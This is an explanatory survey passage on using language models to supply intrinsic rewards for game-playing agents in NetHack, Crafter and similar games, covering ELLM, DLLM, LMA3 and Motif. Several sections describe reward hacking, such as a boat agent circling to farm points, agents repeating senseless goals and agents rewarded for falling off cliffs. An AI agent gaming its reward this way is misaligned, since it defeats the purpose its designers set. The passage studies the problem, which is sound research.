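# Language models as a source of intrinsic reward for agents in open-ended games

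## Sparse rewards, intrinsic rewards and the games used as tests

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training gradually makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. This works well when rewards are frequent. In a large game they may be very rare, because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random can play for a very long time without doing anything the game rewards.

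From 2023 onward, several research groups tried to fill this gap with judgments from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an untrained agent that picks up a key. The agent has no reason to connect the key with a locked door, as a person would at once. Human writing is full of such connections, and a language model can pass them on to the agent as reward.

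### How an agent learns from reward

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, illustrates the process. Suppose the player's character, the hero, is in a closed room with a locked door. The agent receives an *observation*, which consists of a map made of letters and symbols, a row of status values such as health and hunger, and sometimes a line of text. It then picks an *action*, such as kicking the door. The game works out the result, such as an open door or an injured hero, and returns a new observation and a reward. The cycle repeats until the hero dies or time runs out, which ends the *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights.

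Since an action may pay off only much later, training aims at the *discounted return*, which adds up all the rewards of an episode but counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) presented the software that most researchers use to train agents on NetHack. One of its tasks gives a reward of 100 when the hero reaches the staircase down. If the staircase is 500 steps away, that reward is discounted to about 61 at the start of the episode when γ is 0.999, and to less than 1 when γ is 0.99. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, and the goal of training is to find a policy with a high value.

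### Why a distant reward teaches a beginner nothing

The learning algorithm makes an action more likely when the return that followed was better than expected. If every episode so far has returned zero, no action looks better than any other, and the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise is easy to define and captures the goal accurately, but gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The algorithm needs that gradient to adjust the weights. An agent seldom reaches its first reward by luck. If success required one exact sequence of 20 moves, with four choices at each, a random player would find it about once in a trillion attempts.

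Real games are easier, because many routes lead to the same place, but the same pattern appears in experiments. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. They started the agent in the room farthest from the goal and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial.

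In NetHack, the results depended on the task. After a billion steps of training, the agents of Küttler and colleagues reached the staircase in 50 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the type of hero. The game occasionally places a staircase near the starting point, so even an untrained agent sometimes finds one, and the skills it learns in easy dungeons may help it in harder ones. The Oracle, a character who lives several levels further down, is never near the start, and no agent found it apart from one lucky episode.

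### Novelty bonuses

An *intrinsic reward* is an added reward that does not come from the task and is meant to guide exploration or learning. The *task reward*, also called the extrinsic reward, is the one the game or the experimenter gives for the task itself. A common intrinsic reward is the *novelty bonus*, which the agent receives for reaching states that are rare or hard to predict, whether or not they are useful.

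The simplest novelty bonus is based on visit counts. If the agent has been in a state n times, it receives a reward of 1/n or 1/√n, so the reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.01 or 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus for familiar places soon falls close to zero, and the agent gets more reward at the edge of what it has explored. But counts are only useful when states repeat. In a large game, nearly every screen differs a little from every earlier one, so a plain count would treat them all as equally new.

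In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (RND), Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the count with a prediction error. Their method uses two neural networks, each of which turns an observation x into a list of numbers. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's own observations to reproduce the target's arbitrary output, and the bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the distance is small for familiar screens and large for unfamiliar ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its scarce rewards, the best agent trained with both the bonus and the game's own points often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

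NetHack proved harder. When Küttler and colleagues added the RND novelty bonus to the task reward, success on the staircase task rose from 77 to 91 percent for a monk but fell from 80 to 67 percent for a wizard. No agent with the bonus found the Oracle. Agents trained on the bonus alone made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the game generated the same dungeon every time. Küttler and colleagues had reason to expect little from novelty, because an agent in NetHack constantly reaches states it has not seen before, so novelty does little to distinguish the states that matter.

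### The noisy television

Novelty can also draw an agent toward something worthless. Suppose an agent's bonus is its error in predicting what it will see next, and it comes across a television showing random static. Its predictions improve with practice everywhere else, so the bonus there shrinks toward zero, but it can never learn to predict the static and therefore gets the most reward by staying at the television. Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in their maze study by adding a television to a wall and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training.

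RND was meant to keep agents from being drawn to random noise, because its predictor only has to reproduce a fixed function of the current screen, and that function's output can be learned even for static. A small experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) suggests that whether this works depends on what the networks receive as input. The agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the other half, each cell shows a new random pattern at every visit. A separate network learns to predict the pattern at each cell the agent visits, and the experiment measures that network's final error on the learnable half. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.1.

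| What guided the agent | Final error on the learnable half (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, with the pattern as input | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, with the position as input | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the unavoidable part | 1.86 |

Each burst of static is a new input for the RND predictor, which probably explains why the bonus stayed high on the noisy side. Visit counts did poorly against random moves, but that result is weaker evidence because the grid has no obstacles, so a random walk easily drifts into the learnable half. Random moves would work less well in a dungeon with locked doors.

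One remedy for noise, shown in the last row of the table, is to reward the agent only for errors that further learning can remove. This does not help with novelty that is learnable but useless. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) mention the unique configurations of furniture in a household, which an agent could keep enumerating without doing anything a person would want. To favour useful discoveries over merely new ones, the reward needs information about what people find useful, which neither counts nor prediction errors contain.

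### NetHack and Crafter

To win NetHack, the hero must descend through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, and then escape through five even harder final levels. The game generates a new dungeon for every episode, drawing on over 450 items and 580 types of monster. The agent can choose from 93 actions, including eating, praying and reading scrolls. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models.

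NetHack is convenient for work with language models because it displays text messages, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues report that these messages appear on about 10 to 20 percent of screens. A message usually describes what has just happened, so it can serve as a *caption*, a short text that a language model can judge without seeing the map.

Researchers rarely ask an agent to win. They set it smaller tasks:

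- The **score** task pays the increase in the game's own score, which early on comes mostly from killing monsters and descending. Rewards are fairly frequent. The score is an imperfect measure of play, since expert players can win the game while keeping it low.
- The **staircase** task pays once, for finding the way down. Klissarov and colleagues pay 50 for entering the second dungeon level, and add harder versions that pay only at the third or fourth.
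- The **oracle** task pays once, for reaching the Oracle, whom the game places at random between levels five and nine. The payment is 1,000 in the original software and 50 in the Motif experiments.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a smaller and faster game that simplifies the building game Minecraft to two dimensions. The player gathers food and water, collects materials, makes tools and fights off zombies. There are 17 actions, and each episode has a new map. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. The game defines 22 achievements and gives a reward of 1 the first time the player unlocks each one in an episode. It also adds 0.1 for each health point regained and subtracts 0.1 for each one lost.

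Many achievements have prerequisites. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which the player must make at a table. *SmartPlay* (2023), another set of games for testing language models, describes the tree of prerequisites as seven levels deep. An agent that has not yet learned to collect wood therefore gets no practice with diamonds.

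Hafner also trained agents without the task reward and scored them by the geometric mean of their success rates on the 22 achievements, which gives extra weight to rare achievements. RND scored 2.0 percent, random play 1.6 percent and human experts about 50 percent. Unlike NetHack, Crafter supplies only images, so researchers must caption them before a language model can evaluate what happens in the game.

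### Where the language model comes in

A language model can suggest goals, compare events or choose tasks for an agent. ELLM, the system of Du and colleagues, uses a language model to generate goals that suit the agent's present situation, such as chopping a nearby tree, and rewards the agent for reaching them. In Motif, the model picks the better of two captions describing events, and a small network learns from many such choices to score any caption. ONI, the system of Zheng and colleagues, collects choices of this kind while the agent is training. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find worthwhile and new, given what the agent can already do, and the agent practises those.

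In all of these systems, a separate policy chooses the actions. *BALROG* and *SmartPlay* instead test language models that read a description of the game and select every action themselves. Klissarov and colleagues avoid this approach, reasoning that evaluating is often easier than generating. A model can recognise that an open door is a good sign without knowing the controls. Computation is also a constraint, because training can take billions of steps, and Zheng and colleagues consider it infeasible to query the language model at every one.

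Other researchers have a language model write code that computes the reward from the game's state. Zheng and colleagues note that these methods need either the game's source code or a detailed description of its variables. The methods also suit only rewards that can be written as short, explicit rules, and it is unclear how such code would handle images or free text like NetHack's messages.

### The combined reward and reward hacking

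When an agent receives both kinds of reward, the usual method is to add them with weights:

r_total = α₁ · r_int + α₂ · r_task

Klissarov and colleagues use the reward α₁ · r_int + α₂ · r_task, where r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_task is the task reward, and the experimenter chooses α₁ and α₂. In some experiments they set α₂ to zero, so the agent receives only the intrinsic reward. Zheng and colleagues write the reward as r_task + β · r_int. For positive weights, the two forms are equivalent when β = α₁/α₂, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

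The ratio of intrinsic to task reward affects which policy is best. Suppose the intrinsic reward is weighted by β = 0.1, and an agent on the oracle task finds a way to get an intrinsic reward of 1 on each of 1,000 steps. Ignoring discounting, it collects a weighted total of 100, twice the task reward for reaching the Oracle, without ever going near the Oracle.

*Reward hacking* means collecting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) treats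 the targets as an extra reward for intermediate steps, which changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent actually trains on. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its value under the other. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

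J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a change of policy which looks like an improvement by one measure is a loss by the other. The condition is very easy to meet. If policies may choose their actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies the same. Hackability establishes only that a bad trade exists, and a particular agent may never find it. The noisy television is a trade that agents do find: *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching it as reward hacking, since the agent maximises its total reward by staring at the screen.

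## Rewarding the agent for goals a language model suggests

ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs", rewards an agent for achieving goals that a language model has just suggested. Du and colleagues wanted these goals to be varied, to make sense to a person (for example, chopping a tree rather than drinking one) and to suit the agent's situation. In their experiments, the agent first trains on this reward alone, which they call pretraining, and receives the task reward only afterwards.

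### One step of ELLM in Crafter

The system repeats the same sequence at every step of the game:

1. A *state captioner* turns the scene into text. In Crafter this is a fixed template that reads the game's internal data. It lists the kinds of object in view, the contents of the inventory and any health value below its maximum.
2. The system sends the caption to a language model, in this case OpenAI's Codex. The prompt also contains the verbs the agent may use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" The model replies with a short list of suggested goals.
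3. The system deletes every goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
4. The agent acts, and a *transition captioner* describes the step. The simple version prints the verb and noun of the action, such as "chop tree".
5. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns the caption and each remaining goal into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
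6. The system compares the caption with each goal and pays the highest similarity, provided it passes a threshold.

The comparison uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. For a caption c, a goal g and the embedding function E,

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

If g₁, …, g_k are the goals left after the deletions and T is the threshold, the intrinsic reward is

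r_int = max sim(c, gᵢ) if this maximum exceeds T, and 0 otherwise.

This example uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.8. The agent faces a tree, with a cow nearby and a sapling in its inventory. The language model suggests "cut down tree", "attack cow" and "place plant". The system deletes "place plant" because the agent has already planted a sapling in this episode. The table shows the rewards for two possible actions.

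| Remaining goal | Similarity to the caption "chop tree" | Similarity to the caption "eat tree" |
|---|---|---|
| "cut down tree" | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| "attack cow" | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Reward paid** | **0.91** | **0** |

Chopping the tree earns a reward of 0.91, and that goal then disappears for the rest of the episode. Trying to eat the tree earns nothing, because its score of 0.62 is below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, the same attempt would earn 0.62 even though the agent hadn't chopped the tree. This would be a *false positive reward*, a reward for something the agent did not achieve. If the threshold is very high, the agent may miss a reward for a goal it did achieve, because a correct caption in unusual words can score too low.

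The reward for each success is between T and 1, so planting a sapling is worth about as much as making an iron tool. The reward also depends only on the step the agent has just taken, because the system generates a new list of goals at each step. Zheng and colleagues later tried ELLM in NetHack with a simpler bag-of-words comparison in place of these embeddings.

### Two ways of asking, and the cost

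The Crafter prompt is open-ended, meaning the language model may write any goal. With a closed-form prompt, the system instead lists the possible goals, asks the model a yes/no question about each one, and accepts a goal when the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". Du and colleagues used this form in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a house. One of their example questions is whether a clean sock belongs in the drawer. Yes/no questions limit the goals to a known list, but they work only where someone can write out that list in full.

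At about 0.02 seconds per query, querying the language model at every step of a 5-million-step run would have taken 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers therefore stored every answer and reused it whenever the same caption came up. Captions recur often in Crafter because the template names kinds of object without giving their number or position. By the end of the project, new runs needed almost no queries. The smaller versions of GPT-3 were cheaper but gave worse results.

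### What the agents learned

The original Crafter makes exploration easier by having a single "do" action whose effect depends on what the player is facing, such as attacking a zombie or drinking water. Du and colleagues replaced this action with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed absurd attempts such as drinking a furnace. An agent in this version can waste far more time, so common sense should help it more. Du and colleagues also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a table. Undoing these two simplifications changed the results only slightly and did not change the ranking of the methods.

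They trained five agents per method, each from a different random seed, and counted how many of the 22 achievements each agent unlocked per episode during pretraining.

| Source of the reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle: only sensible, achievable goals, with exact rewards | about 9 |
| ELLM | about 6 |
| RND, the novelty bonus based on prediction error | under 3 |
| APT, which rewards states far from those in memory | under 3 |
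| Any verb and noun, sensible or not, once per episode | under 3 |

The comparison with the last row is the most informative because that agent was rewarded for the same kind of event as the ELLM agent, under the same once-per-episode rule, but no language model had removed the pointless goals. Most of the difference between their results (under 3 and about 6) therefore comes from the choice of goals.

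The language model may have copied some of its good suggestions from the examples in the prompt. The examples named seven goals, including six of the ten different good goals that earned reward. Du and colleagues tested this possibility with a second prompt that had only two example goals and longer instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. Pretraining went as well as before, which makes mere copying an unlikely explanation, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

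The researchers next tested whether pretraining helps with each of seven tasks: place a crafting table, attack a cow, make a wood sword, mine stone, chop four trees in a row, collect water and then chop grass, and plant two saplings in a row. Mining stone was so hard that they also rewarded the intermediate steps.

The obvious approach is *fine-tuning*, which continues training the pretrained network on the new reward. In Crafter, this worked poorly for ELLM and every other method. Agents often lost their earlier skills soon after the switch, including walking up to objects and using them. Du and colleagues suspect this happens because rewards become less frequent. During pretraining, the network learns to predict frequent rewards. The task gives few, so the agent's usual actions suddenly look worse than predicted, and training makes them less likely. Lower learning rates and rescaled rewards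 only partly solved the problem.

The researchers got better results by training a new agent from scratch and replacing half of its random actions with actions from the pretrained policy to guide its exploration. With this method, ELLM was the only approach to achieve some success on all seven tasks. The version that receives its current goals as an input did best on average, but it had extra help because the researchers gave it the sequence of subgoals that each task required. Results varied widely between seeds, especially for skills such as making a wood sword, which ELLM agents seldom learned during pretraining.

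Fine-tuning did work in Housekeep. The researchers used four scenes, each a single room with five misplaced objects, and determined the correct places from a survey of people's opinions. Unlike in Crafter, the agent has only low-level actions such as turning, moving forward and picking things up. ELLM had the highest success rate during pretraining in three of the four scenes, and after fine-tuning it matched or beat the other methods. The suggested goals were nearly the same as the task, so the reward changed little between pretraining and fine-tuning.

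Housekeep also shows how much the agent's success in pretraining depends on the language model's accuracy. The model correctly rejected 88 to 94 percent of the wrong places. It recognised 86 and 88 percent of the right places in the first two scenes but only 50 and 67 percent in the other two. Pretraining success was much higher in the first two scenes. Some of the apparent errors were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

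### Which goals earned the reward

Du and colleagues sorted the Crafter goals into four groups and compared how often the language model suggested goals in each group with how often the agent earned a reward for them. Unlike the average of six achievements, this comparison shows what else the agent was doing for its reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
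|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Senseless | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible | make path | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Senseless goals made up a sixth of the suggestions but a third of the rewarded goals. Under the second prompt, they made up more than half of the rewarded goals.

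Much of this pattern arises because the transition captioner names the action the agent attempted, not its effect. "Mine grass" is one of the 260 actions, so an agent that tries it while facing grass gets the caption "mine grass", which matches the goal even though the agent gains nothing useful. The word "path" is not among the nouns the agent can use, so no action produces the caption "make path" and the agent is never rewarded for that goal. Most goals that are wrong for the situation go unrewarded because the object is missing, as when the model suggests drinking with no water nearby. The exceptions are goals such as mining stone without a pickaxe, where the stone is present and the attempt alone counts as success.

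The loss of unachievable goals explains only part of the increase. Of the suggestions that were either good or senseless, 20 percent were senseless under the first prompt and 38 percent under the second. Senseless goals earned a larger share of the reward, 32 and 55 percent. The agent must therefore have completed them more readily than good ones, probably because many senseless goals require no materials or tools.

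These rewards did surprisingly little damage, since the second prompt produced equally good exploration. The rule that each goal earns a reward only once per episode probably limited the damage. An agent can collect its reward for mining grass in a step or two, and then it has to find something else to do. When Du and colleagues removed the rule, the agent learned only to repeat a small set of easy goals, much like the boat that circled in its lagoon. Motif guards against the same behaviour with an episodic count, which shrinks repeated rewards.

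The goals Codex left out did more lasting harm. It never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the player needs before mining any stone. An agent might make the pickaxe by accident, but it would receive no reward, since there is no task reward during pretraining either. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a gap like this can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. They suggest adding a novelty bonus such as RND, telling the language model what the agent has achieved so far, putting knowledge of the game into the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the game.

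### Errors from a learned captioner

The results so far depend on captions taken from the game's own data, which would not be available for a robot or an unfamiliar game. Du and colleagues therefore trained a transition captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Its captions are full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood." The same event can be worded in many ways, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

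They then took recordings of an expert agent and checked which goals the system would reward for each real achievement. On average, it missed the correct goal 11 percent of the time. It always missed one goal, "chop grass", because people had described the result (a new sapling) and not the action. Chopping a tree often earned the reward for "chop grass" as well as its own. False positives like this were common between goals that shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect".

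The learned captioner hurt ELLM more than it hurt the other methods, though ELLM still performed fairly well over three seeds. The system used the captioner only on steps where an action had succeeded. This made the test milder, because a failed attempt could not earn a reward through a mistaken caption.

### DLLM: rewards in imagined play

ELLM rewards the agent only when its very next step completes a goal. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to longer stretches of play. Its system, DLLM, contains a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict what will follow from an action. The agent practises on sequences of 15 steps that the world model simulates. At each step, the world model also predicts an embedding of the transition caption, which DLLM compares with up to five goals from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.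 The agent can therefore earn a reward for a goal several steps ahead.

At imagined step t, the reward is

r_int(t) = α · Σₖ wₖ(t) · iₖ,

where the sum covers the goals that pass the similarity threshold for the first time in that sequence. The factor wₖ is the similarity, α is a fixed weight, and iₖ is the current price of goal k. The price comes from RND applied to the text of the goal. Goals that come up often become easy for the RND predictor, so their price falls over the course of training. A goal can thus lose value across episodes, whereas in ELLM it returns at full price in every new one.

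On Crafter's standard measure, the geometric mean of success rates, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4 percent after 1 million steps and 38.1 percent after 5 million. DreamerV3, the world-model agent that DLLM builds on, scored 14.5 percent after 1 million steps, and a related agent called Dynalang scored 16.4 percent. Dynalang is the closer comparison because it received the language model's goals as input but no reward for reaching them.

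In a Minecraft task with 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, DLLM averaged 10.0 points over five seeds, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3 and 0.3 for ELLM. The underlying learning algorithms also differ, so ELLM's low score does not isolate the effect of the goal reward.

Liu and colleagues also changed parts of the reward one at a time in Crafter:

- When a goal could pay repeatedly within one imagined sequence, performance fell significantly.
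- With prices that never declined, the agent did slightly better at first and much worse later.
- Doubling the weight α was catastrophic. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent was pursuing the intrinsic reward at the expense of the game's reward. Halving α cost only a little.
- When the language model proposed goals without seeing the agent's situation, performance dropped significantly but stayed above Dynalang's. These goals were not entirely random, because the model still knew what kind of game it was.

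More accurate suggestions did not always produce better agents. In Crafter, 39 percent of GPT-4's goals did not suit the situation, compared with 21 percent for GPT-3.5, yet agents trained with GPT-4 did somewhat better. However, 38 percent of GPT-4's goals were within the agent's reach and not yet achieved in the episode, compared with 17 percent for GPT-3.5. An unsuitable goal usually earns no reward, as in ELLM, while a good new goal can teach the agent something.

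### LMA3: a language model as the judge

ELLM can reward only what its captioner can describe, which is the main criticism of it in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023). Training a captioner requires knowing in advance roughly what the agent might do, which is a drawback for open-ended learning. Captions of single steps also leave out goals that span several steps, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

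LMA3 uses a language model, ChatGPT, to set goals and judge success in a text game set in a kitchen, with episodes of 25 steps. ChatGPT proposes a goal and breaks it into two to four subgoals that the agent has reached before. After the episode, it reads the whole record and lists up to ten things the agent did, whether or not the agent was trying to do them. It then judges whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, each subgoal and each item on the list. This last step also checks the list, which may contain things that never happened.

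LMA3 found about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes, though many described the same behaviour. Some were simple, such as slicing a yellow potato, and others were vague, such as "waste food". For a stricter test, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals that were hidden from the agent. An exact checker found solutions to about 98 percent of these goals in the agent's stored action sequences.

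The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 100 episodes, 56 of them successes and 44 failures. It rejected 9 percent of the successes and accepted 9 percent of the failures. Wrongly accepted failures could persist because LMA3 stores only the shortest action sequence the judge has accepted for each goal. If the judge wrongly accepts a short sequence, that sequence replaces a longer one that works. The same judge also measured how well the agents had mastered their own goals, so those success rates include its mistakes.

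The LMA3 experiments don't show that this approach works for ordinary reinforcement learning, because the kitchen was identical in every episode and the agent replayed stored actions instead of training a neural network as other systems do. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method to save money. Their experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost about $4,400. They estimated that a neural policy that could handle varied surroundings would need about a million episodes, which would cost about $22,400 for a single seed at 2023 prices.

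### Whether false positives do more harm than missed rewards

The designer of such a system has to choose between a generous reward and a strict one, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for a strict one in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They studied agents that follow written instructions and receive rewards from a vision-language model, which compares images of the agent's behaviour with the text. One of their systems, ELLM-, keeps ELLM's similarity reward but takes its instructions from a fixed list written by human experts, so it tests the reward separately from the language model's suggestions.

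The similarity-based reward model gave high scores even when the agent's behavior did not match the instruction. It did this when recordings were played backwards, when "do not" was added to the instruction, and when the agent had done only half of the task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, ELLM- scored 10.8 percent, while the same learning algorithm scored 16.8 percent without any added reward.

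The Crafter result needs some caution because the fixed instructions led toward a diamond and did not cover emergencies such as a zombie attack, so the agent might have done badly even with a perfect reward model. Still, the reward model had done very well beforehand on test recordings, where over 98 percent of the successes it reported were real. Those recordings came from expert play, though, and a learning agent does things that experts never do. It also repeats whatever earns reward, including behaviour that the reward model rewards by mistake.

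For a cleaner comparison, Huang and colleagues used exact positions from the game to simulate the reward model in the first three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. This let them add errors of a known kind.

| Reward | Success rate | Learning measure (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0% | none succeeded |
| Game reward and perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Game reward and RND | 100% | 0.550 |
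| The same, with perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| The same, with small rewards for coming near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| The same, with instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

In the last row, the agent kept walking toward the exit, following the final instruction. It had skipped the earlier instruction to fetch the key, so the door stayed locked. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with RND alone as the extreme case of missed rewards, since it receives none for following instructions. That agent did far better than the agents with false positives, and they conclude that false positives are worse than missed rewards.

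The first two rows limit that conclusion. Without RND, the agent never succeeded when it received no instruction rewards and always succeeded when it received perfect ones. Missed rewards were harmless only because the RND bonus was already encouraging exploration. ELLM has no such bonus during pretraining, which is why the missing wood pickaxe mattered so much. Huang and colleagues caution that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

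The location of a false reward also seems to matter. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the misplaced rewards drew agents to cliffs and a locked door. In Crafter, each senseless goal took ELLM's agents little more than a few steps, and they could then carry on exploring.

Huang and colleagues propose a stricter reward called BiMI. The agent receives it once, and only when the similarity passes a high threshold. BiMI also subtracts the frequency of the instruction's recent apparent successes, so an instruction that always seems to succeed brings almost no reward. In the navigation game Minigrid, BiMI raised the score of ELLM- from 19.4 to 33.6. In Crafter the score fell from 10.8 to 9.4, because a player has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction penalises those actions. Even in Minigrid, a novelty bonus alone reached 55.5, and adding BiMI and ELLM- to it gave only 56.2. The combination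 improved greatly on the novelty bonus only in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A high threshold also helps when a model answers yes or no. *VLAW* (2026), a study of robot learning, uses a vision-language model to judge whether a robot has completed its task. The model's direct yes/no answers too often counted failures as successes. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced these false positives, although the check covered just 40 recordings.

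### ELLM with a newer language model

A stronger language model does not by itself make ELLM much better. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3, a far more recent model than Codex. They used Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, and trained five seeds per method for 5 million steps.

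| Method | Score | Game steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm with no language model | 24.8% ± 5.7 | 13,530 |
| ELLM | 28.4% ± 2.5 | 90 |
| SGRL, the authors' own system | 33.8% ± 1.5 | 1,850 |

ELLM's lead over PPO is smaller than the variation among the PPO runs, and neither method collected a diamond. The lead may be small partly because the game lacked the hundreds of mostly useless actions that Du and colleagues had added, so the language model had less to rule out. Qi and colleagues also queried the model only once every 200 steps to save time, which probably left many goals out of date. Even with so few queries, ELLM ran 150 times more slowly than PPO.

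SGRL avoids most of these queries by having a language model write a program that generates goals, then asking the model to revise the priorities every 2 million steps. It also uses the goals differently, giving them to the policy as an input and applying a filter that can block actions that do not serve them. The filter blocks nothing at the start, tightens until 40 percent of the way through training, then loosens and blocks nothing for the last fifth. Qi and colleagues found that keeping the filter strict throughout helped early in training but led to lower scores after 10 million steps, 38.5 percent compared with 43.9 percent.

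## Turning a language model's comparisons of events into a reward

ELLM gives roughly the same reward for every goal, while Motif gives different rewards for different events. In Motif, the language model compares pairs of game messages, and its judgment on each pair is a *preference label*. A small network, the *reward model*, turns many of these labels into numbers, so the language model never has to score an event itself.

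Motif works in three phases: labelling the pairs, fitting the reward model, and training the agent. It uses the language model only in the first phase. While the agent trains, the reward model runs at every step of the game, which takes far less computation than querying the language model.

### Labelling half a million pairs

The messages came from agents that Klissarov and colleagues had trained for a billion steps to maximise the game score. The researchers saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, so the dataset includes both clumsy early play and more skilful later play. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The dataset held about 10 million observations but no actions or rewards, and the researchers drew 500,000 pairs from it.

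The labeller was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The prompt asked it to do four things in order:

1. Describe what it knew about NetHack, including the goal of the game.
2. Favour play that raises the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.
3. Analyse the two messages using only their text and its knowledge of the game.
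4. Answer 1, 2 or "None".

If the reply contained no recognisable answer, the program queried the model once more. It dropped the pair after a second failure. About 90 percent of queries produced a usable label. When the two messages were identical, as with two blank ones, the program recorded "neither" without querying the model.

Klissarov and colleagues published two of Llama 2's replies in full. Llama 2 chose "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." over "It's solid stone." It chose neither when comparing a blank message with "It's solid stone." Both answers are sensible, but in explaining the first, Llama 2 treated the staircase as a chance to go deeper, although it leads up. The label records only the answer, so the reward model is trained the same way whether or not the reasoning was sound.

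The method also depends on the labeller's knowledge of the game. The researchers asked an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about NetHack and got the answer that it was a first-person shooter. Llama 2 70B had good knowledge of the game but was slow. On their code page, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that labelling 100,000 pairs takes about 72 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) that was several years old at the time. At that rate, the full set takes about 360 GPU hours, or 45 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

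### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a neural network that reads a message character by character and returns one number, r(o), for the observation o. To connect these numbers with the labels, Motif uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It converts the numbers for two observations into the probability that the labeller prefers the first:

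P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = e^r(o₁) / (e^r(o₁) + e^r(o₂))

Training adjusts the network's weights, φ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

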